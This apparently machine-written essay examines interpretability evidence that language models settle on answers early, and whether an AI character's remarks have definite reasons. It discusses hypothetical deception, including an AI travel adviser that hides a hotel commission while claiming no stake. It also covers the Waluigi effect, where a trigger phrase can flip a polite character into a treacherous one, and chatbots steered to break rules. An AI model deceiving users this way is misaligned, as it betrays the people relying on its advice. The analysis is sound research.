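# Internal evidence that language models settle on an answer before stating it, and what it shows about a character's reasons

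## How a model writes a text, and how an answer is read off it early

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is. Even when it explains first and answers last, its answer sometimes takes shape before the end. Researchers have found cases where they can read a rhyme, a word or a conclusion off the network's internal activity before the model has written it. This bears on a question about the characters that such models voice, such as the helpful assistant in a chat product. Such a character says several things on the way to its answer, and sampling the same conversation again may produce a different answer that gives the earlier remarks a different point. If the model has internally settled on its answer before stating it, does each of those remarks have one definite reason? A reason is definite, or determinate,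 if the facts up to the moment of the remark already fix it, whatever text follows.

### Tokens and sampling

Language models read and write tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or other symbols. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this distribution as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$ in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

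In an invented example, a model voices a travel adviser. A user writes that she has a week free in June, likes quiet evenings outdoors and cannot decide between Lisbon and Oslo, and she asks the adviser to explain before choosing. The adviser replies that on a short trip the evenings matter most, and then recommends Lisbon. The prefix at any point in a text is everything up to that point, and a continuation is any of the many texts that could follow it. A researcher cuts the reply off after the remark about evenings and samples the rest again ten times, which is called regeneration. The adviser names Lisbon in nine runs and Oslo in the tenth. The remark about evenings fits either city, because Lisbon's evenings are warm and Oslo's sky stays light until late.

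Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, would hide the tenth case, because the program then always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. If "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.9 where the city's name comes, the program picks Lisbon every time. It also does so if "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.51 and "Oslo" 0.49. An answer that appears every time under greedy decoding may therefore have been close to a coin toss, and only random sampling reveals this.

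### Layers and attention

The network's computation over a text forms a grid, with token positions along one side and layers, the successive stages that process each token, along the other. At each crossing the network computes a vector, a list of numbers called an activation. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, report that a 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly released model, has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. That makes about 200,000 numbers for each token.

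Two kinds of component do the work in these layers. One kind, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes information within a single token position. The other, attention, moves information between positions. For each position $i$ an attention layer computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of the positions up to and including $i$, turns the matches into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

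$$m_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{m_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ the resulting weight, $o_i$ the output and $d$ the length of the vectors. When the adviser is about to name a city, attention can bring in what earlier layers computed at "June", at "outdoors" or at the end of the user's message. Something the network works out early can therefore affect a word many tokens later.

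### The model and the character

The adviser and the network are different things. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make this distinction for commercial assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a network learns to simulate many sorts of people and fictional figures by learning to predict large amounts of text. Further training then refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose lines the network writes. The three researchers regard the Assistant as a very different type of entity from the network. A shorter version of the account, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, compares such characters with Hamlet, whose beliefs and goals people can sensibly discuss although he is not real.

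Characters of this kind can be less definite than Hamlet. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than committing in advance to one well-defined role. In the same way, it can play a guessing game without ever having picked an object. They were writing mainly about networks without the further training, which may fix a character more firmly. Marks and colleagues, who write about assistants after that training, are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and whether the network might also acquire some agency of its own.

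The distinction holds however that turns out. Activations and probabilities belong to the model, while recommendations and the reasons for them belong to the character, if they belong to anything. For example, "The adviser stressed the evenings because Lisbon's are warm" is a claim about the adviser. The methods described below all measure the model, so a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about the character from their results.

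### What all continuations share

The sums in the attention formula stop at $i$, and the remaining components work on each position separately. Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on the token there and its place in the text. Each layer then computes a new vector for that position from the previous layer's vectors at the same position and earlier ones. Therefore, in every layer, the activations at position $i$ depend only on tokens 1 to $i$.

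The activations over a prefix are the same for every continuation of it. The network's state is therefore identical in the run that ends in Lisbon and the run that ends in Oslo, up to the end of the remark about evenings. The runs diverge because the random draw, which happens outside the network, picks different tokens, and later positions then read those tokens.

Software that serves models to the public relies on this. When a user asks for several random samples from one prompt, Kwon and colleagues' system stores the prompt's keys and values once and shares that copy among all the samples. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes the same reuse from one turn of a conversation to the next. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) states that the stored entries of two requests are identical only up to the first position where their tokens differ, as argued above.

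In practice, two runs over the same prefix can have slightly different activations. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order depends on how many requests the server handles at once, so even greedy decoding can produce different texts. These differences come from other users' requests, not from the text that follows the prefix. When two branches read one stored copy of the prefix, its activations are identical for both.

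The prefix also includes any notes the model writes that the user never sees. Some systems allow such notes, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could record a choice in them. Two conversations that look the same to the user may therefore have different prefixes and different activations. If the adviser had hidden notes, they would be part of the text up to the remark.

None of this shows what the shared activations contain. Before the adviser speaks, they may already make Lisbon a far more likely answer than the other city, or they may make the two almost equally likely.

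### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is the simplest way to look for the answer before the model states it. The researcher collects a few thousand conversations like the adviser's and records, for each one, the activation $h$ at the last token before the reply and the city the adviser finally names. She then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the city from the activation. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which researchers first used widely to study grammatical properties. If the probe beats chance on conversations it was not trained on, the answer is decodable at that position.

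The answer is read off at a token before the reply because activations affect only what comes after them. If a representation of Lisbon arises only after the adviser has finished talking about evenings, it cannot have contributed to that remark.

A good probe score shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a network can carry information that no later step uses. A poor score may only mean that the probe was too simple. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, conclude that any claim that a model plans must rest on causal evidence. Getting that evidence requires changing the activation and observing the output.

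Steering does this by adding a vector to the model's activations. The researcher takes the average activation in conversations that ended in Oslo, subtracts the average from those that ended in Lisbon, and adds the difference to the activation before the adviser's reply while the model generates. If the adviser now names Oslo far more often, the vector affects later computation. If the opening remark also changes, say from evenings in general to the late northern light, the vector also influences what the adviser says before naming the city. A careful experimenter repeats the test with an arbitrary change for comparison. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified features (internal units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept) linked to a planned word, the model did better on their task. Amplifying random features did not produce this improvement.

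Steering can push a model's internal signals well beyond their normal strength. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the "antonym" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and switched on "synonym" ones, so that it gave synonyms where the prompt asked for opposites. They set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, and the switch began to work at about four times. This result shows that the model can act on the signal, but not whether a signal of normal strength produced the answer in the unsteered run.

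Activation patching avoids the problem of strength by using a value the network itself produced. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves an activation from the Louvre run, writes it over the matching one in the Colosseum run, and sees how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. For the adviser, she writes a second conversation in which the user likes "bright" evenings instead of "quiet" ones and the adviser recommends Oslo. She saves the activation just before the reply and puts it in the same place in the original conversation. This leaves unchanged everything the two conversations share, such as the language, the month and the pair of cities, so a shift towards Oslo has to do with the one word that differs.

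The direction of the swap determines what she learns. If putting the Oslo activation into the Lisbon run stops the model from recommending Lisbon, the activation it replaced was necessary for that recommendation. If putting the Lisbon activation into the Oslo run makes the model recommend Lisbon, that activation was sufficient. Neither result implies the other. Suppose the preference for Lisbon is available both at the word "outdoors" and at the last token before the reply, and either is enough to produce the recommendation. Overwriting the activation at only the last token then changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which, after one component was disabled, others restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

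*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching supports "definitive causal claims". That is fair for the prompts in the experiment, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result covers only those prompts and the difference between them. Swapping "quiet" for "bright" can locate what carries this preference, but it doesn't explain why the adviser began with evenings rather than, for example, the cost of flights.

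An attribution graph is meant to trace the whole route from the prompt to one output token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build it from a "replacement model" of the network, in which features replace the MLPs. For a given text they hold the attention weights fixed, add error terms to cover the remaining difference from the real network, and compute how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity of the source times the weight of the connection. They then prune the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of its nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. A graph for the adviser's "Lisbon" might run from "June" and "outdoors" to a feature for warm evenings, active just before the reply, and from there to a feature that promotes the word "Lisbon".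 The remark about evenings would need a separate graph, because each graph starts from one output token.

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. The stand-in is also imperfect. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model agreed with that model's most likely next token on half of a varied set of test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

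Lindsey and colleagues therefore went back to the real network and intervened. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers Austin, and the graph suggested a route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The matching test on the adviser would suppress the "warm evenings" feature before the reply begins, then check whether the adviser still names Lisbon and still opens with the evenings.

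## Twenty questions with no object chosen

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues use the game to argue that a model can give consistent answers without having chosen an object. They imagine a person who tells a chat system such as ChatGPT to think of an object without saying what it is. The system answers her questions consistently, and when she gives up and asks for the object, it names one that fits every answer. She then regenerates that last reply, and sometimes the system names an entirely different object that also fits.

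Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the system had thought of an object at the start. They conclude that it never commits to an object and generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. Every object consistent with the conversation so far remains possible, and each new answer rules some out. They describe these objects as "in superposition", a phrase from quantum physics, by which they mean a probability distribution over the possibilities.

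They care about the object mainly as a stand-in for the character, whose possible roles they believe the model keeps open in the same way. They decline to say whether the network explicitly represents any of these alternatives. Their claim is about behaviour, so it would still hold if researchers found that no activation corresponds to a cat.

They add in a footnote that the shortcoming is easy to repair, since the system could record an object in hidden notes or, in encoded form, in the visible conversation. A transcript in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) shows what happens without such a record. The user asked Google's Gemini 3 about the secret six-letter word it was supposed to be keeping. In the notes accompanying its reply, Gemini acknowledged that it had never written a word down and prepared to propose "RHYTHM" because it fit the letters so far. It admitted this to the user and offered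 to print a hash at the start of the game, a short code computed from the word that lets the guesser check it afterwards. A hash would fix the word only if the model had computed it from one, since a made-up string would probably match no word. The admission is weak evidence about the network, because a model can write such an explanation from descriptions of language models in its training text.

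### Wheeler's version

The physicist John Archibald Wheeler had already described people playing the game this way in *Law Without Law* (1983). In his story, the players agree not to choose a word while the guesser is out of the room. Each can answer as he pleases, provided he has in mind some word compatible with his own answer and all the earlier ones. The guesser, who doesn't know this, gets quick answers at first and then slower and slower ones. When he finally asks whether the word is "cloud", the answer is yes, and everyone laughs.

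Wheeler used the story to illustrate quantum physics, in which, in his view, an electron has no definite position before someone measures it. In the game, different questions would have led to a different word. Tufino (2026) connects this "surprise version" with the case of Shanahan and colleagues in *Demystifying the oracle*, and the two are closely alike.

Wheeler's rules complicate the comparison, though, because every player had a word in mind when he answered. A guest who said the thing was not alive may have been thinking of a lamp, which would have given him a definite reason for his answer even though the group had not agreed on a word. A model might likewise settle on "cat" for one answer and something else for the next. Showing that no object lasts through the game therefore does not show that the individual answers lacked reasons.

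### How far the answers narrow the field

Suppose that the character has just said "yes, it is an animal", and that the model, if the user asked for the object now, would name a cat with probability 0.5, a dog with probability 0.3 and a horse with probability 0.2. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.5(1) + 0.3(1.737) + 0.2(2.322) \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}$$

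Two regenerations agree if both name the cat, both name the dog or both name the horse:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$$

So they agree 38 percent of the time. The user now asks whether people ride the animal, and the answer is no, which rules out the horse. If the answer fits the cat and the dog equally well, their probabilities keep the same ratio and become $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. The uncertainty falls to 0.95 bits and the rate of agreement rises to 53 percent.

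The reply could also have been yes. If the model's answers follow the same probabilities, that happens one time in five. Only the horse is then left, so the uncertainty is zero and every regeneration gives the same object. In that run, the random draw of one word has determined the object.

A guesser playing against a person might know that he usually picks a cat, sometimes a dog and occasionally a horse. Her uncertainty would also be 1.49 bits, but he has already picked one of them and she doesn't know which. If she could rewind the game to the last question and ask it again, he would name the same animal each time. Regenerating the model's answer tests whether it had likewise settled on one object.

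The test needs enough runs. With the first set of probabilities, all ten regenerations would name the same animal in only about one in a thousand sets of ten. If the cat had a probability of 0.95, all ten would name it 60 percent of the time, and the other possible answers would not appear.

Shanahan and colleagues describe the outcome without giving counts. Tufino built a classroom version, limited to ten questions, and reports one game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model is told that it is thinking of an object but is not given one. Once the object was established as man-made, the user asked whether it was relatively small. Sixteen replies sampled from the same history were 14 yeses and two noes. Continuing the game from a yes led to a lamp, while continuing from one of the noes, with questions about whether the object carried people and had four wheels, led to a car.

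This variation is evidence that the model holds no fixed object, though slightly weaker evidence than Tufino takes it to be. "Relatively small" is vague, so someone thinking of a chair could answer either way. The text of the two games also differs from the disputed answer onwards, so the car may have appeared because of the "no", in which case it is little evidence of the model's state before that answer. Regenerating only the final reply, as Shanahan and colleagues propose, avoids both problems.

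Agreement between regenerations can also mislead. Tufino's students asked why a model whose answers vary between lamps and cars keeps reaching the same solution to a textbook physics problem. He attributes this to the problem leaving very few acceptable continuations. Similarly, after enough questions in a guessing game, only one familiar object may fit, and every regeneration will name it whether or not the model had chosen it at the start.

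### The argument against definite reasons

Cases like these support an argument about the character's earlier statements. Applied to "yes, it is an animal", it runs as follows:

1. If the answer had a determinate reason, the reason was that the object was some particular thing, such as a cat.
2. A determinate reason depends only on the facts up to the moment of the answer, and all continuations share those facts.
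3. Different continuations name different objects, and each object fits everything the character has said.
4. Nothing in the shared facts singles out one of these objects as the one behind the answer.

It follows that no one object was the reason, and hence that the answer had no determinate reason.

One possible objection to the first premise is that the character had a more general reason for saying yes: every object still open was an animal. This could explain the answer only if it was true before the answer. If a chair or a lamp was still open then, the answer itself removed it, so the removal cannot explain the answer. The second premise follows from the definition of a determinate reason and the fact that a network's activations over a prefix do not depend on what comes after it. The third premise comes from regeneration.

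The fourth premise, the no-selection premise, is the one that internal evidence could overturn. The premise is that nothing in the text or the activations had picked out the cat and led the character to say yes. This can be true even if the objects are not equally likely. In the example, the prefix favours the cat but leaves the dog a 30 percent chance, and favouring the cat is not the same as having chosen it.

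Regeneration alone cannot establish this. A thought experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, by the independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026), shows why. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". After more conversation, the user asks for the number. The program uses greedy decoding up to that question and random sampling for the final reply, so one run may end in a 3 and another in a 7. Both runs contain the same text until the final reply, so the network is in the same state in both, and they cannot have held different secret numbers.

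So either neither run held a number, or both held the same one and at least one of the final replies misreported it. Shanahan and colleagues leave out the second possibility when they say that a real choice could not account for the varying replies. A person who has thought of a cat will normally say "cat" when asked, but a network that represents a cat may not always do so, because the program draws the word at random and sometimes picks a less likely one.

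The request to reveal the number is also new text, which changes the network's state before the reply begins. Shkolnikov therefore warns against treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice, an error he calls deferred commitment. Likewise, a final reply that names a dog does not prove that the cat played no part in the earlier "yes". In his own tests with two openly released models, the replies were spread over ten options, which makes one hidden choice unlikely there. But he accepts that networks can represent a target and that activations can supply evidence of this.

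Evidence against the premise that the model has chosen no object would have to come from the moment it answers. A researcher would look for a representation of "cat" in the activations just before the word "yes", then replace it with the corresponding activation from a run about a chair. If the answer changed to no, the "cat" representation would have helped cause the original answer. Replacing it with a representation of "dog" would not test this, because a dog is also an animal. The finding would hold for every continuation of that prefix, including those that later name a dog.

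Such a result is conceivable. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model's probabilities over a fixed set of answers can stabilise before it starts to write one, and that they then match the answer it gives, even when that answer is wrong. But the questions in that work have correct answers, which the text before the reply can help to determine. An instruction to think of any object gives the network much less basis for settling on one.

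### From objects to motives

Shanahan and colleagues draw a parallel between the object in the game and the role being played. Roles include motives, which matter more than whether the object was a cat or a dog. Stafford, in *"Yes, and" mode*, extends the point to a chat system's personality and intentions, which he says "exist only in the performance".

The travel adviser who is helping a user choose between Lisbon and Oslo warmly tells her early on, "I have no stake in which city you choose." In one continuation, she asks whether the adviser earns anything from bookings. The adviser says no, and nothing later casts doubt on it. In another, the adviser admits that a hotel in Lisbon pays a commission and that the friendliness was a way of winning her trust. The same prefix can lead to a continuation in which the adviser was sincere or one in which the adviser had been pretending from the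 start.

The second continuation has to reveal the adviser's earlier motive. If the adviser becomes greedy only halfway through, the early warmth may have been sincere in both continuations, and the case no longer resembles the cat and the dog.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives the classic statement of the pretending case. In Nardo's example, a prompt has a character called Bob declare that croissants are terrible. A reader might take Bob at his word, or might suspect a story about a breakfast tyranny in which Bob secretly loves croissants and is deceiving the police. Nardo holds that a model continues the text as a mixture of both characters, and calls the sincere one a "luigi" and his opposite a "waluigi", after two Nintendo characters. The Waluigi effect is the further claim that after developers train a model to have some desirable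 property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite from it. Nardo's reasons include that rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, and that a detailed description of a character already contains nearly everything needed to describe the character's opposite.

Nardo also conjectured that conversations tend to end with the waluigi. A single rude reply permanently rules out the polite character, but the rude character remains possible after any number of polite replies because it may be pretending. If there is some chance of a rude reply at every step, the switch seems bound to happen eventually.

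Readers of the essay found a mistake in this. Suppose that the sincere character is always polite, that the pretender is polite half the time, and that the two start out equally likely. Each polite reply then doubles the odds in favour of sincerity, and after $n$ of them the probability of the pretender is

$$P(\text{pretender} \mid n \text{ polite replies}) = \frac{(1/2)^n}{1 + (1/2)^n} = \frac{1}{2^n + 1}$$

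After ten polite replies, the probability that the character is a pretender is 1 in 1,025. Even if the conversation never ends, the chance of ever getting a rude reply is one half, the same as the chance that the character was a pretender at the start. Other readers defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can take in only a limited stretch of text. If it could take in only the last ten replies, the probability of the pretender would never fall below 1 in 1,025, and the switch would eventually come in a long enough conversation. That minimum roughly halves with each additional reply the model can take in, so the defence is much weaker for models that can take in long conversations. Nardo eventually conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable".

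Evidence for the wider effect is mixed. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply from September 2023, argues that it should not occur for simple properties already present in the training text. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it an empirical phenomenon and gives a mathematical account of how it could arise, but that account doesn't measure how often it happens. Many of the usual examples are anecdotes. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect*, the forum's summary page, cites prompts that got chatbots to break their rules and a story in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot longed to be free. Those chatbots date from early 2023, and users had often steered them towards rebellion.

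The argument about reasons needs much less than Nardo claimed. It requires only that a polite text leaves open both a sincere character and a pretender, and that each has a real chance of appearing in a continuation. Training need not make pretenders more likely, and conversations need not drift towards them. Nardo's reply to the critics describes the hardest case, in which the pretender behaves exactly like the sincere character until a particular phrase triggers a change. Before that phrase appears, no number of polite replies shifts the odds between them. If training had made treacherous continuations extremely rare in a commercial assistant, the third premise would have little support and the argument would not apply.

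### What this means for lying

Whether the adviser's remark was a lie depends on the adviser's motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition of lying is universally accepted, but the traditional one has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it.

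The conditions concern the speaker at the time of speaking, so a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it or it happens to be true. In a story by Sartre that the encyclopedia retells, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find him there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner still lied to them.

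The adviser's case does not fit this pattern easily. "I have no stake in which city you choose" is honest in the continuation where the adviser is sincere and a lie in the one where the adviser earns a commission. If the prefix leaves the adviser's belief and intention open, then there was no fact, when the adviser made the remark, about whether it was honest or a lie. Someone who reads the confession in a saved conversation and concludes that the adviser lied at the start is relying on one of many possible continuations, and another would have given her no reason to think so.

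This problem doesn't affect every earlier remark. "Evenings in Lisbon are warm in June" is true, and an adviser who believes it isn't lying by this definition, even if they say it to fill a hotel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "palter" for a true statement made in order to mislead. In that case, only the intention to mislead would be in doubt.

*Lying and Deception* notes that some philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Dropping that condition would not settle the adviser's case, because the adviser's belief would still be open. Calling the whole exchange fiction does not help either. The encyclopedia allows that an actor who speaks a false line does not lie if he does not intend the audience to believe it, but the user is not watching a play, and she may book the hotel. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chat system literally has beliefs or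 intentions, though they accept that it can play a character who has them. They suggest regenerating answers to tell those the system simply makes up from false ones it gives in good faith. The adviser's remark would have been a lie whatever came next only if something in the prefix fixed what the adviser believed and intended. A hidden note about the commission could do that, and perhaps so could an activation that represented the commission and shaped the remark.

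## Choosing a word to fit one not yet written

An activation can supply the reason for an earlier remark only if it represents something the character has not yet said and also influences the words leading up to it. Researchers have tested this on a very small scale with the choice between "a" and "an". In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is correct only because "accountant" begins with a vowel sound, yet the model has to write "an" first. Unless the model gets the article right by luck, its activations at the word "is" must already carry information about the noun, or at least about its first sound.

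### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to write that word somewhere after the next token. The second, backward planning, is that it also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. In the example, a representation of "accountant" active at "is" must lead the model to write "accountant" two words later and "an" in between.

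Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the early representation does not explain the word "is", because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the city was called, and a model can predict it without knowing the capital. Similarly, finding "Lisbon" in the activations before the travel adviser's reply would not explain why the adviser began with the evenings.

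Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter test. Suppressing the early representation must change the next token and at least one token between it and the planned word, and must remove the planned word from the text. Read literally, this excludes "an accountant", because nothing stands between the article and the noun. In one of their cases, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, was writing a program to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After the name of the list it wrote a comma, which let it add an instruction containing the index "1". When the researchers suppressed features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket instead and "1" never appeared, so it had written the comma because of a digit several tokens later. On other programming tasks, and sometimes on neighbouring tokens of the same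 program, they found that the model chose each token without such preparation, which they call improvisation.

### Articles and verbs in the Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen studied five of the Qwen-3 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases openly. The five range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Each test sentence leads towards a particular word, and the short word before it must agree with it. The Spanish example in the table means "The sea animal with eight tentacles is the octopus".

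| Choice | Example, with the expected ending in italics | Sentences | Recall of the harder form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is *an accountant* | 458, of which 105 need "an" | "an": above 0.8 only in the 14-billion model |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there *is 1* | 360 | "is": perfect from 8 billion upwards |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es *el pulpo* | 411, of which 188 need "la" | "la": never above 0.6 |

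Recall for a given form is the share of sentences needing that form for which the model predicted it. Recall for "a" was above 0.8 in every model. The two smallest models predicted "a" every time, which is correct for 77 percent of the sentences, so overall accuracy alone would have made them look competent.

When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number of animals. But small models that had to choose the verb themselves produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but it did not affect which verb they chose before it.

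To see whether the noun influenced the article, Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks called transcoders to replace the model's MLPs with features, as in an attribution graph. They looked for features active at "is" that either promoted the expected noun or responded most strongly to texts containing it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated others that promote "an".

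They then set the features for the planned noun to zero in sentences where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied those features by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made the correct article less likely in sentences that need "an", and multiplying made it much more likely. Zeroing is better evidence of how the model normally works, because it adds no unusually strong signal. Multiplying also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often get "an" wrong. These models had far fewer planned-noun features active in the sentences they got wrong than in those they got right, so their errors come partly from a representation of the noun that is too weak or missing.

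Both interventions changed almost nothing in sentences that need "a", probably because "a" is the default. It is the more common article in English, and a model favours it whatever noun is coming. A model without its features for "therapist" still writes "a", and one without its features for "accountant" tends to write "a" too, which is then the wrong article. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model wrote "an" because of "accountant", but gives little support to the claim that it wrote "a" because of "therapist", since it may have written "a" by default.

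The verb task followed the same pattern, with the interventions having an effect only where the answer was "is". In Spanish they did little, mainly because few features for the planned noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

The researchers had more success in Chinese, where a noun usually needs a particular measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten sentences, they turned down the features for one noun and turned up those for another. In the most responsive model, this produced the new noun's measure word in 52.2 percent of cases. The sample is small, but the measure word changed to suit a different noun, which removing a signal cannot show.

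### Blocking the indirect route

The link from "accountant" to "an" could be a coincidence. Each feature adds a vector to the model's activations, and the vector for "accountant" might happen to raise the score of "an" directly. If another mechanism raises the scores of both "a" and "an" wherever an article is needed, the small increase from "accountant" would be enough to favour "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planned-noun features again while holding all other features at their original values, so that the planned-noun features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing them did less damage than before, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Much of the earlier effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

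These tests measured the article, so they are mainly evidence about backward planning. In another experiment, the researchers amplified planned-noun features while models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, which is evidence that the same kind of feature also causes the noun to be written, but they seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, help explain how a noun affects its article. In three open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, they found a single direction in the token vectors that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. They located it using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". The direction then classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, including "hour" and "university".

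Kim and Lee next looked at Wikipedia sentences just before the model writes "a" or "an". A probe that predicted the word after the article included the right word in its top five guesses about 90 percent of the time. They then replaced the sound component of this prediction with the value typical of the other article. At the best layer, the model switched articles in roughly 84 to 90 percent of cases. Half of the 2,000 test cases had started with "a", so the intervention worked in both directions. This is compatible with the Qwen-3 results, because deleting a noun only leaves the default article in place, while supplying the opposite sound can override it.

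Their results also suggest that size is not the only factor. Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters passed this test, although Qwen-3 models of similar size always wrote "a". Kim and Lee had kept only sentences in which the model correctly predicted both the article and the next word, which selects for cases where the noun is easy to predict.

### Steering from the end of a question

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, intervened earlier, before the answer began. They assembled 500 questions for 20 intended nouns and paired each noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". Most of the questions point clearly to one noun, but others, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", don't favor either noun in the pair. The prompt included two solved examples, with the answers "a bicycle" and "an airplane", to show the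 model how to phrase its answer.

To steer from "eye" to "heart", the researchers took the difference between the average activations at the end of 13 questions about each noun and multiplied it by 1.5. They added the result at a single token, which was the last word of the question, the question mark or the line break after it, depending on which worked best for the model. They tested this steering on questions they had not used to compute the difference.

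They did this in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the article shifted in the predicted direction in all of them. Steering towards "heart" made "a" more frequent and "an" less frequent, although the model had not yet written the noun. The target noun also became more frequent. This worked quite well with neutral questions, but when the question clearly pointed to the other noun, the target remained far less common than in answers to questions that pointed to the target. Maar and colleagues suggest that the planned answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one of them affects only part of it.

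The vector could also change the article directly, rather than by changing the planned noun. The averages differ in everything that separates questions about eyes from questions about hearts, which may include a tendency to write "an".

A smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B addresses this problem for verbs. The model completed answers beginning "Now there" to 80 questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The correct answer was 1 for half the questions and 3 for the other half. Without steering, the model chose the right verb and the right number at least 97 percent of the time. When the answer was 1 and the researchers steered towards 3, the model wrote "are" in 52.8 percent of cases but never wrote "3". When the answer was 3 and they steered towards 1, it wrote "is" in 9.4 percent of cases and "1" in 9.0 percent.

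The figures were much higher for the question about the keys, at 93 percent for "is" and 58 percent for "1". To check whether the verb alone had caused the new number, Maar and colleagues wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". So the vector must have affected the number by some route other than the verb, which suggests that it carried the planned answer.

This is evidence of planning in some cases, which is all Maar and colleagues claim. Each answer had only ten test questions, so if the one about the keys was among them, it accounts for almost all of the 9.4 percent. The larger effect, in which the verb changed to "are" and the number stayed the same, is what one would expect if the vector acted on the verb alone.

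### Whether "an accountant" is one unit

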